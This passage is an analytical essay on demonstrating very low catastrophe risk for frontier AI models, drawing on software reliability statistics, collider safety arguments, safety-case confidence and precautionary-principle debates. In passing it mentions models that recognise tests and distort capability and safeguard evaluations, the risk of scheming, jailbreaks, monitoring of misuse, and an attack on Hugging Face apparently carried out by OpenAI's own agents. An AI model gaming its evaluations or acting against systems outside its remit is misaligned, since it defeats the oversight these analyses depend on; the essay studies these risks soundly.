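If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. A bound of 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million trials if the system fails once.

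In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain that "95% confidence" in this bound means that a system with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of producing such a good record. They distinguish this from a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound, which is an easy misreading.

The developer of the hypothetical model could not demonstrate the final claim through trials. Each trial would be a year of public use, and the developer would need about 300,000 such years without a catastrophe.

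A safety case avoids this problem by dividing the claim into parts. The developer estimates the unmitigated risk of 1 in 1,000 by other means, then only has to show that the safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attacks that would otherwise succeed. By the rule of three, about 300 attacks, all unsuccessful, would be enough. A large company could afford that many. But each trial would have to be a sustained attack by someone as capable and patient as a real attacker. The attacks would also have to be independent of one another and typical of future attacks, which is hard to ensure because real attackers share what they learn. Safeguards may also be unable to stop every attack by skilled attackers, given the UK AI Security Institute's success in finding jailbreaks.

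### Software that must almost never fail

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examined targets such as one catastrophic failure per billion hours for airliners and one per trillion hours for a processor controlling urban trains. Confirming the airliner target would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure, which is more than 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

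The target is not excessive, however. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Finding and fixing faults does not let engineers demonstrate a very low risk either. In tests of one command and control system, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the rest can stay hidden for a very long time. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

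A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers cannot assume that the old version's clean record applies to the new one. AI developers have the same problem whenever they retrain a model or change a filter, as the jailbreak results for GPT-6.2 showed.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could validate such reliability in complex software with the methods of the time, even by combining testing, redundancy and good engineering practice. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in their 1993 paper "The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software."

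In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier work and thought its basic message was still valid. Faster computers had made far more simulated testing possible, but engineers then had to worry about whether the simulation and the program that judged its results were right. Littlewood and Strigini rejected the fixed limits that others had attributed to them on the reliability that engineers can demonstrate, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, and a nuclear protection system with a few lines of code is a much easier case than air traffic control. A frontier AI model is harder still, because nobody can read its design.

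If engineers cannot show that a system meets its target, Littlewood and Strigini see three options. Society can do without the system, use it with limited confidence, or openly accept a less strict target. The third is a political decision about acceptable risk, and they would rather people treat it as one than stretch the technical evidence.

### Adding what engineers already know

The rule of three uses only the test record. Engineers usually know more, for instance that a similar design has worked well. Bayesian statistics can combine such knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Few engineers could defend one. If they choose a distribution for convenience and the tests produce no failures, that arbitrary choice may largely determine the answer.

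Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues apply to self-driving cars, asks for much less:

1. The assessor states only a belief she can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10 million.
2. She considers every prior distribution that fits this belief.
3. She updates each of them on the test results.
4. She reports the least favourable answer.

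Suppose the required failure rate is 1 in a million and every trial succeeds. In the least favourable distribution, the remaining 10% of belief lies just above the requirement, because tests have most trouble exposing a system that is only slightly too unreliable. Write *θ* for the initial confidence, *g* for the rate it refers to, and *t* for the required rate. After *n* clean trials, the assessor can have at least this much confidence that the system meets the requirement:

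*θ*(1 − *g*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *t*)ⁿ]

| Initial confidence in a rate of 1 in 10 million or lower | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence in 1 in a million |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 830,000 |
| 50% | About 3.3 million |
| 10% | About 5.7 million |

Strong prior evidence reduces the testing needed by almost three-quarters compared with the rule of three, while an assessor who starts out sceptical needs more tests than the rule requires. The comparison is rough because the two 95% figures mean different things. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the method makes it feasible to support some claims, but that other targets will remain too high to verify in practice.

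The 90% would be hard to justify for AI. A car may have a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods, and a record of how similar subsystems performed. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for writing safety cases, also describes using confidence that a system has no faults to estimate its long-run survival. Nobody could claim that refusal training has no faults, since every model probably has some jailbreak.

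The calculation also assumes independent trials. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, report that small departures from independence can change the results significantly. They also warn that the most conservative prior for one claim may not be the most conservative for another. An assessor therefore cannot assume that a prior that is pessimistic about the failure rate is also pessimistic about, say, the chance of getting through the next year without a failure.

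### The chance that the argument is wrong

A risk estimate comes from an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report giving the probability of a catastrophe really gives the probability on the condition that its own reasoning is sound. The full probability averages over both possibilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe, if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe, if flawed) × P(flawed)

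Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe, so the reader's overall estimate is about a thousand times the report's. Almost all of that estimate comes from the possible flaw, so lowering the report's own figure would barely change it.

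The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Another analysis found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though many were rounding or transcription errors.

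Mistakes also happen where experts know that lives are at stake. In 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the physics, but they underestimated the yield because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Ord and colleagues therefore suggest checking separately whether the theory is adequate, whether the model suits the problem, and whether the calculations are correct.

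An error could mean that the true risk is either higher or lower than an estimate of 50%, but an estimate of one in a billion has very little room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. One objection is that the method would forbid everything, because no argument is ever certain. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that both are wrong. They also accept that their own paper could be mistaken, but someone who gave it only a 10% chance of being right would still raise the estimate in the example from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

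The same formula causes trouble for the invented model. If *q* is the chance that its safeguards do nothing, and they otherwise work as claimed, then

risk = *q* × 1/1,000 + (1 − *q*) × 1/1,000,000

| Chance that the safeguards do nothing | Risk per year | Against the limit of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | Passes |
| 0.1% | About 1 in 500,000 | Passes |
| 0.9% | About 1 in 100,000 | On the limit |
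| 1% | About 1 in 91,000 | Fails narrowly |
| 10% | About 1 in 10,000 | Ten times too high |

The developer must therefore be more than 99% sure that the safeguards work. Designing stronger safeguards hardly helps, because even if they removed all the risk when they worked, the chance that they did nothing would still have to be below 1%.

Reducing the unmitigated risk helps much more. If removing dangerous material from the training data cut the unmitigated risk to 1 in 10,000, the model could pass with up to a 9% chance that the other safeguards did nothing. This is a good reason to estimate the unmitigated risk carefully even when the safeguards will eventually count.

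Safeguards that fall short of a thousandfold reduction in risk may still achieve a tenfold one, so assuming that they do nothing is extreme. If they achieve a tenfold reduction when the argument is flawed, a 10% chance of a flaw gives a risk of about 1 in 92,000, only slightly above the limit. A developer can therefore gain a lot by showing that its safeguards would fail only partially.

### How physicists argued that colliders were safe

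Particle physicists have had to argue that a risk was very low without relying on mitigations. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven in New York in 2000, some people worried that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same matter. No filter or containment would have helped, so the physicists had to argue that the collider could not cause the disaster.

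Physicists had theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets do not exist, and they pointed out that cosmic rays have been causing collisions like the collider's in space for billions of years. Busza and colleagues inferred limits on the risk from the survival of the Moon, while Dar and colleagues used the rate at which stars explode. Dar and colleagues' main limit was a 1 in 50 million chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten planned years. Busza and colleagues' limits ranged from 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on their assumptions.

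In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) argued that these limits were far too weak to reassure anyone by themselves. With about 6 billion people alive, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone equals an average of 120 deaths. He doubted that anyone would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Busza and colleagues' weakest limit allowed an average of 60,000 deaths. In their first draft, they wrote that an even weaker limit, about 1 in 10,000, left a comfortable margin of error, but they withdrew such comments after Kent criticised them.

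These figures were upper limits, and the true risk may well have been zero. Kent accepted that, but argued that anyone who relies on a limit alone should ask whether the experiment would be acceptable if the risk were exactly that high. He drew a comparison with British policy on radioactive waste, and thought the acceptable chance of killing everyone should be well below 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, and lower still if future generations count.

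The Moon's survival is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Kent noted that the stated limits correspond to an average of one dangerous strangelet over the Moon's lifetime, and at that rate the Moon would still have had about a 37% chance of surviving. For 95% confidence, the average would have to be three (the "rule of three"), which would make each limit three times weaker.

Kent did not dispute that the theoretical arguments might be sufficient, and Busza and colleagues came to rely on them. But a long argument can go wrong in many places. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the analysis by Dar and colleagues. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the analysis would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is far higher than the stated risk. The analysis did turn out to overlook that people can only observe a world that has survived, which makes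 the Earth's survival weaker evidence of safety than it appears. RHIC had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this and corrected for it. Their corrected limit on the risk was below one in a trillion a year, so the conclusion held.

Physicists made a better safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, where the main worry was black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any black holes would evaporate, and that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge and so would already have shown up in nature. They also argued that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers some of the ways the others could fail.

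Mangano, a physicist who assessed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, published no probability of catastrophe, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that he once spoke of a chance below 1 in 10⁴⁰. Such a number has little practical meaning, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning must be enormously larger.

The LHC has since run for more than a decade without a catastrophe. But ten such years show, with 95% confidence, only that the annual risk is below about 26%, and even that bound ignores the fact that nobody would be left to record a catastrophe that destroyed the world. Nearly all of the confidence in the LHC's safety comes from physics.

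### The same doubt about inability arguments

The collider reports made inability arguments. AI developers who make such arguments face the same doubt, with much weaker theory to support them. They cannot use a law of nature to show what a model of a given size is unable to do. Their only evidence is that the model failed certain tests, and those tests may have been too hard or badly run.

Suppose a second invented model appears harmless in tests, and its developer puts its unmitigated risk at 1 in a million. If the tests missed a dangerous ability, the actual risk is 1 in 1,000. These are the same two numbers as before, so a 10% chance that the tests missed something makes the overall risk about 1 in 10,000. The model passes only if that chance is below about 0.9%.

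If the risk limit and the possible harm are the same, proving that a model is safe without safeguards is as hard as proving that safeguards make it safe. A regulator who distrusts tests of safeguards therefore has no reason to accept tests of capability more readily.

But a developer who is allowed to count safeguards has a second argument. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests missed a dangerous ability, and a 5% chance that the safeguards would do nothing if the model had it. Neither argument is good enough alone. If the two errors are independent, the chance of both is 0.5%, and the risk is about 1 in 170,000, which is below the limit. A regulator who refuses to count the safeguards would put the risk at ten times the limit and reject the model.

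The errors in the two arguments may not be independent. A model that recognises tests could distort both the tests of its abilities and the tests of its safeguards. In the worst case, the safeguards would fail whenever they were needed, and the second argument would add nothing. The developer would have to use different teams and different methods to get much benefit from the second argument.

This makes the precautionary demand harder to meet than the safety-case demand, though how much harder depends on the model. If the model probably lacks a dangerous ability, the developer loses a useful second argument, but if it clearly has the ability, the developer has no argument until its safeguards may count. The standard of proof also matters. A regulator who requires the absence of reasonable doubt, as in *Waddenzee*, would refuse a model with a 0.5% chance of a serious error if that doubt were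 reasonable, even though the average risk was within the limit.

### How confident a safety case can be

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to state directly how much confidence a small part of a safety case deserves. They took a claim from the hacking safety case by Goemans and colleagues that if attackers use the model for a new kind of cyberattack, the developer will notice and take the model offline within seven days. Monitors have one day to detect the attack, staff have five days to update the safety case, and the company then has one day to withdraw the model.

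This fragment has seven parts that must all hold, counting the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claims. If the parts are independent, the developer must be about 99.3% confident in each one to be 95% confident in the conclusion, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. A full safety case has many more parts. Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be extremely hard to reach, especially for claims about future events.

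The argument that the invented model's safeguards work would need to be more certain. If it had seven such parts, and a mistake in any of them meant that the safeguards did nothing, each part could have at most about a 1 in 775 chance of being wrong.

Multiplying probabilities in this way can be too pessimistic. Each extra assumption lowers the total, so a developer who writes down every assumption scores worse than one who leaves half of them out. The parts may also succeed or fail together, since the same staff and budget might support both the monitoring and the withdrawal of the model. And a developer with two separate arguments for the same claim should have more confidence in it, not less.

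Barrett and colleagues also noticed that judging how much risk remains if the monitoring is slow would require estimating the harm from attacks that nobody can predict, a problem that better arithmetic would not fix.

To estimate the probabilities of the individual parts, they propose having several language models act as a panel of experts, giving estimates and then revising them. They say these estimates would be more reproducible than those of human experts, and potentially more transparent. The estimates might still be inaccurate, and models with similar training may share the same mistakes.

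Even when a confidence figure is reliable, the average risk can exceed the limit. Suppose a regulator requires 95% confidence that the invented model's risk is below 1 in 100,000. A developer would meet this requirement even with a 4% chance that its safeguards do nothing, but the model's average risk would be about 1 in 24,000, four times the limit. The regulator should therefore also ask how high the risk would be if the safeguards did nothing.

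### Numerical limits and false precision

Probabilities like these are useful for a decision only if someone has said how high is too high. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, proposed that AI companies set limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they will accept, as aviation and nuclear regulators do. For example, a company might require that a model not raise the probability of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points.

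They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model, because testers can measure abilities more reliably than risk. A company would first decide how much risk of a biological attack was acceptable. It would then work out how capable a model could become, and with which safeguards, before the estimated risk exceeded that level. This would address the later complaint by Ziosi and colleagues that capability thresholds are not tied to any concrete accident.

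A limit set in advance is harder to adjust to suit a finished model, and Kent wanted limits for collider experiments agreed in advance for much the same reason. But Koessler and colleagues recognise that a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low risk estimates. They think regulators are the most legitimate choice to set the limits, because this requires weighing harms against benefits and deciding how to treat uncertainty.

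Progress since then has been modest, since neither the EU's code nor OpenAI's 2026 governance framework sets a public numerical limit.

Many engineers distrust such numbers altogether. Littlewood and Strigini describe respected colleagues who think that demanding probabilities for design faults wastes money and tempts people to deceive themselves. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can reduce confidence to a single measurement. Barrett and colleagues, who used a method the two developed, report that they recommend numerical confidence mainly for less critical systems, which would exclude the AI models that worry people most.

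The first atomic bomb test illustrates what the sceptics fear. Before the test, physicists considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said in a 1959 interview that he would have stopped the test if the chance had been above three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. Kent could find no calculation that might have produced such a figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told him through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up off the top of his head and that it was far too large.

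The usual reply is that people who make a risky decision without numbers still judge the odds, but in a way that others cannot check. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that imprecise and contested probabilities are common in risk management, and that people have to work with them when a choice is unavoidable. Littlewood and Strigini add that one benefit of using probabilities is that a calculation can show how little confidence anyone can have in a system before its release.

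For the invented model, the 0.9% is the useful number because it shows how certain the developer must be. An assessor can often judge whether the chance that safeguards do nothing is closer to 10% or 0.1% without knowing it exactly. If she can't, calculating the final risk more precisely will not help her.

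## How to decide when the probability of catastrophe is unknown

An assessor who cannot tell whether a safeguard's chance of failing is nearer 10% or 0.1% still has to make a recommendation. Decision theorists call her position deep uncertainty. She can describe the catastrophe but can't give it a probability, or can give only a range so wide that it includes the limit on acceptable risk. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may be this uncertain. They would still set limits, with a margin of safety, and accept thresholds that are "good, not perfect".

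### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Under this principle, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. A government would breach the principle if it did nothing because scientists disagreed, but might not if it did nothing because every available measure cost too much.

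Other versions of the precautionary principle demand more. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, quotes the 1998 Wingspread Statement, under which people should take precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if cause and effect are not fully established. The UN General Assembly went further in its 1982 World Charter for Nature, under which an activity should not go ahead if its potential harm is not fully understood. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed.

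The weak precautionary principle and the rule in the World Charter for Nature lead to very different decisions about AI. Anthropic followed the weak principle when it gave Claude Opus 4 the protections meant for dangerous models before anyone had shown that it was dangerous. Under the Charter's rule, Anthropic could not have released the model, because nobody fully understands the potential harm of any frontier model.

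Critics say that the weak version of the precautionary principle is trivial, because no reasonable person insists on complete certainty before taking precautions, and that the strong version is incoherent, because precautions can also do harm. Steel calls this the dilemma objection.

The weak principle is hard to dismiss as trivial in AI policy, where people do argue that uncertainty justifies inaction. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who wants to postpone any regulation aimed at existential risk until regulators know more. The weak principle rules out that argument, but it doesn't specify what regulators should do instead.

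### Choosing the least bad worst case

Some philosophers have tried to turn strong precaution into a rule that needs no probabilities. The maximin rule compares the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Used everywhere, it would be absurd, since nobody could cross a road to buy bread. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that, in Steel's summary, meet four conditions:

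1. Nothing is known about the probabilities of the outcomes.
2. The precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe.
3. The precaution costs very little.
4. Every alternative to it might end in catastrophe.

Withholding an AI model will rarely meet all four conditions. It prevents a catastrophe caused by that model, but not one caused by a competitor's. It also sacrifices a lot if the model would have been useful. A cheap measure such as screening orders for synthetic DNA would sacrifice less, but no one could promise it would always work.

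Steel objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. When a cheap measure is certain to prevent a disaster, it is the right choice under almost any sensible rule, so the case doesn't show what people should do when the measure is expensive or might fail. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) doubts that Gardiner has found a core, and argues that a mix of precautionary practices from navigation fits people's intuitions better than his single rule.

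Maximin also gives a safeguard no credit unless it removes all chance of catastrophe, which few people who ask for caution about AI safeguards can want. Suppose a filter cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 100 to 1 in a billion. The catastrophe is still possible, so the worst outcome of releasing the model is the same as before, and the filter doesn't count.

A related rule, minimax regret, is to minimize how much worse a choice could turn out than the best choice would have. It can contradict maximin. Suppose a precaution will certainly result in 10 deaths, while doing nothing will result in either 11 or none. Under maximin, the precaution is better, because 10 deaths are fewer than 11. Under minimax regret, doing nothing is better, because it can lead to at most one more death than the precaution, whereas the precaution can lead to 10 more deaths than doing nothing. Writers have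 proposed both rules as the meaning of precaution, but Steel points out that precaution cannot mean both.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons to give the worst case special attention. They are ambiguity aversion, a dislike of acting on unknown probabilities, and risk avoidance, the view that bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when their probabilities are known. The paper favors risk avoidance as a basis for precaution. The choice affects what a developer can achieve by testing. Establishing that the risk is exactly 1 in 10,000 would answer an objection to ambiguity, but it would not by itself answer an objection to gambling with many lives.

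### When the precaution is dangerous too

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made the best-known attack on strong precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that almost every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk of serious harm, so a principle that forbids every such risk forbids "regulation, inaction, and every step in between" (quoted in Druzin et al.). He thinks people miss this because they focus on one danger at a time.

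The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* cites figures showing that 409 nuclear reactors opened in the 32 years before the Chernobyl accident and only 194 in the three decades after it. Many people opposed new reactors as a precaution. But countries without nuclear power often burn more coal or gas, and the OECD asks whether precaution would now favour nuclear power.

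Sunstein proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for cases where people face a potential catastrophe and cannot assign it a probability. Under this principle, regulators should keep a large margin of safety and get it in the least costly way. Druzin and colleagues argue that this would justify regulating AI. They are right that opponents of regulation who cite Sunstein tend to leave the principle out, but it falls well short of justifying a ban. If a regulator could get the same margin by limiting who may use a model, the principle would favour the limit because it would cost less than a ban.

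Steel thinks proportionality, the idea that a precaution should suit the danger, resolves the dilemma. He rejects several alternatives. One is to ignore any harm whose evidence falls below a fixed standard, but this fails whenever the precaution's own side effects meet the standard. Another is to consider only the danger at hand, like a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics against infection without considering antibiotic resistance. Steel sees no justification for leaving resistance out of the decision.

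He develops proportionality into two requirements, consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the standard used to justify it does not also rule it out. Efficiency means choosing the least burdensome of the consistent precautions. Suppose a regulator would withhold a model because it could plausibly help someone start a pandemic. If it is equally plausible that scientists will need the model to stop a natural pandemic, the same standard rules out withholding it. The regulator must then find another precaution, such as giving access only to vaccine laboratories. If it is far-fetched that scientists will need the model, withholding it remains consistent.

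This is an improvement on "ban anything that might be dangerous" because it makes the regulator apply one standard of evidence to both sides. But someone still has to decide what counts as plausible, and most disagreement about AI is about that.

### Whether precaution contradicts itself

In 2006, the philosopher Martin Peterson tried to prove that precaution is incoherent as a decision rule. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2024) restates and extends his argument. Under one version of the rule, an option is unacceptable if it is more likely than another to cause a catastrophe, and both options are acceptable if they are equally likely to cause one.

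Two versions of a model could each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe but differ in their chance of causing a hospital outage that everyone survives, which is 10% for version A and 90% for version B. The rule accepts both versions. But nearly everyone also believes that, other things being equal, a bad outcome should be as unlikely as possible. Only version A is acceptable under that principle, so the principle and the rule are inconsistent.

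A supporter of precaution can avoid this result by dropping the second part of the rule and letting lesser harms break ties. Peterson has another theorem for that case, which relies on an Archimedean condition. Roughly, the condition is that a large enough benefit can outweigh a small enough increase in the chance of catastrophe. A rule that always puts avoiding catastrophe first violates this condition. It would bar a model from the market even if the model saved 20,000 lives a year and raised the annual chance of a catastrophe by only one in a trillion.

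Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied in 2017 that Peterson's theorems covered too few cases, because they assumed that people can compare the likelihood of any two events and the value of any two outcomes, while the interesting uses of precaution are those where people can't. Stewart then showed that the contradictions arise without those assumptions, even if some outcomes can't be compared, as long as the rule gives an answer where comparison is possible.

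The theorems count against giving absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe. They are less of a problem for a limit on its probability, such as 1 in 100,000, because below the limit a developer may weigh catastrophe against everything else. It is still odd that a model just over the limit fails no matter how much good it would do, but regulators in many fields accept this because a fixed limit is easy to enforce.

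### When the largest disasters dominate the average

So far, the catastrophe in the invented model has had a fixed size. Martin Weitzman, an economist who studied climate change, argued in 2009 that uncertainty about the size of a disaster can outweigh everything else in the calculation. He pointed out that limited data often leave a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of a loss falls slowly as the loss gets larger. If each further loss also hurts people more as they approach destitution, the expected loss can be infinite. He called this the dismal theorem. An analyst can avoid an infinite result by setting a maximum loss, but her answer then depends heavily on the maximum she chose.

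A simplified case that counts only deaths shows how this happens. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that kills at least 1,000 people, and that attacks ten times as deadly are ten times as rare. Attacks that kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people then account for about 2.3 expected deaths a year, as do attacks that kill between 10,000 and 100,000, and each tenfold band above that. But if attacks ten times as deadly are only five times as rare, each band accounts for twice as many expected deaths as the one below it. Most of the expected deaths then come from attacks that kill hundreds of millions of people, about which there are no data.

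William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that Weitzman's theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value people place on avoiding further loss grows without limit as they approach ruin. He thought the second condition unreasonable, because it implies that society should give up almost everything to remove a tiny chance of extinction, for instance from an asteroid. Weitzman's critics also pointed out that people can learn about a danger and change course before the worst happens.

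Nordhaus was right that an infinite estimate can't guide policy. The loss must be capped at the world's population, but the estimate still depends heavily on the probabilities assigned to the most extreme outcomes. A regulator can reduce this problem by setting a separate probability limit for each size of disaster, with a much lower limit for the largest. The point about changing course is weaker for AI than for the climate. Warming takes decades, whereas the attack on Hugging Face was over before OpenAI knew that its own agents were probably responsible.

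According to the OECD, the statistician Nassim Taleb and his colleagues would apply precaution only to ruin and use ordinary risk management for everything else. This limit makes the strong principle easier to defend, but it would not cover an attack that killed a million people if civilisation survived.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome can depend entirely on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose an assessor can say only that a model's residual risk is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000, and the limit is 1 in 100,000. A developer who has to prove that the risk is below the limit will fail, and so will a regulator who has to prove that it is above.

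Druzin and colleagues, law professors in Hong Kong, argue that AI developers should carry the burden of proof because they hold the information. They borrow the point from Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice. When New Zealand tried to reopen its case against French nuclear testing in 1995, Weeramantry wrote in dissent that the party creating such a danger may hold most of the evidence about it. Similarly, a treaty on the north-east Atlantic required states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea to report studies showing that this would harm neither people nor marine life.

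This argument has limited legal support. Druzin and colleagues concede that reading the precautionary principle as a reversal of the burden of proof does not yet have enough international backing. In a 2010 ruling on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting their treaty but did not therefore reverse the burden of proof. Courts have been more willing to let governments act on uncertain evidence than to require them to do so. In a case about asbestos, for example, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body allowed a government to base health policy on the views of a respected minority of scientists.

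McGinnis sees an overwhelming case against regulating AI for existential danger now, because he regards that danger as speculative and the benefits of AI as certain. But even if AI in general is certain to bring benefits, releasing one particular model this month may add little if last month's model was nearly as good.

The argument from information also has a gap, because developers lack some of the relevant information themselves. A developer knows far more than anyone else about its training data, safeguards and unpublished test results, but it does not know what attackers will think of. The UK AI Security Institute has repeatedly found jailbreaks that developers had missed. What developers know is a good reason to require them to disclose it and admit outside testers, but a weaker reason to require proof of something they cannot know either. Druzin and colleagues would keep a model off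 the market until its potential harms are "fully understood", a standard that no amount of disclosure could meet.

Safety cases already put the burden of proof on the developer, so the two sides differ over how strong that proof must be. A developer might reasonably have to show that its safeguards probably meet the risk limit, with a margin, and not release the system if it can't. Uncertainty would still count against release, but a developer with good evidence could meet the standard.

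### The case for comparing

People who take the comparative view think a regulator should compare the consequences of releasing a model with those of the alternatives, rather than ask whether the model is safe enough. A small risk may be unacceptable if the model is a toy, while a larger one may be worth taking if the model would speed up treatment for a common cancer.

The OECD imagines a modern regulator deciding whether to approve the first steam engine, knowing what people know now. The regulator might well refuse because of global warming. But the engine also helped lift much of humanity out of scarcity, and nobody in 1800 could have predicted either result. The OECD would have the regulator allow small trials of the engine, review its effects at intervals and change the rules as evidence came in.

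Other developers' models complicate the comparison. FAR.AI found that some models cost far less to jailbreak than others, and an attacker who can get what he needs from the cheapest has little reason to attack the rest. Withdrawing the best-protected model would therefore deprive its honest users of it but barely hinder such an attacker.

Delay also has drawbacks, and some people doubt that it would produce the proof the strict view demands. Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases encourage bad reasoning, considered a company that builds AI better than top human experts at nearly all mental work within four years. He put the chance that it could make a "high-assurance" case at under 20%. Such a case would be a thorough argument that the total existential risk from the company, over its whole life, was below about 0.25%.

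He had two main reasons. First, the company would probably have to protect the model's weights against the most determined attacks by the most capable states, and he thought no company was likely to manage that in time. Second, it would have to rule out scheming. Even if nearly all the evidence were favorable, he could imagine lowering his estimate of the chance of scheming only to about 3%. Further safeguards would then have to cut the risk another twelvefold, and he thought there was about a 40% chance that monitoring and restrictions couldn't achieve even a tenfold cut without an unacceptable burden.

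Greenblatt therefore expected a company that waited for such a case to wait for years and drop out of the race. He did not want a relatively responsible company to do that, because it could use its own systems to reduce the danger from other companies. Events since then fit his forecast fairly well. For example, OpenAI's training pause, announced in August 2026, lasted only two weeks.

These are one person's estimates, and he says they depend heavily on his prior beliefs. If no company can show that such a system is safe, a reader could equally conclude that governments should stop all companies from building it. Greenblatt thought governments were unlikely to do so in time, but that prediction does not justify taking the risk.

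Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, proposes a way to proceed before the evidence is mature. Other industries took decades to develop rigorous risk management, and AI could take as long, so he finds it unrealistic to hold back either AI or regulation until then, as some people propose. He suggests that companies publish rough safety commitments early, try them, and improve them as problems appear, much as they do with products. Critics should then worry less about the commitments' initial lack of rigour and ask how often a company revises them and whether it resolves the questions it left open.

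Karnofsky, who later went to work for Anthropic, recommends releasing safety rules early, not dangerous models. But the two are hard to separate, because a company learns whether its rules work mostly by running models under them. It can fix a rule after a mild failure, but after a catastrophic one the fix would come too late. Revisions can also weaken the rules.

### When every developer cites the others

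Anthropic's 2026 revision dropped the company's unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while the rest continued without strong protections, the world could become less safe. The least careful companies would then set the pace, and the developer that paused would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier.

Every company can argue that its model adds little risk because competitors offer similar ones. Suppose five companies offer equally dangerous models, and any attacker who loses access to one can switch to another. Withdrawing one model would prevent no attacks, so each company can truthfully report that its marginal risk is zero. Withdrawing all five would prevent every attack that depends on them. Under the comparative method, no company is responsible for any of this danger, even though the five together create all of it.

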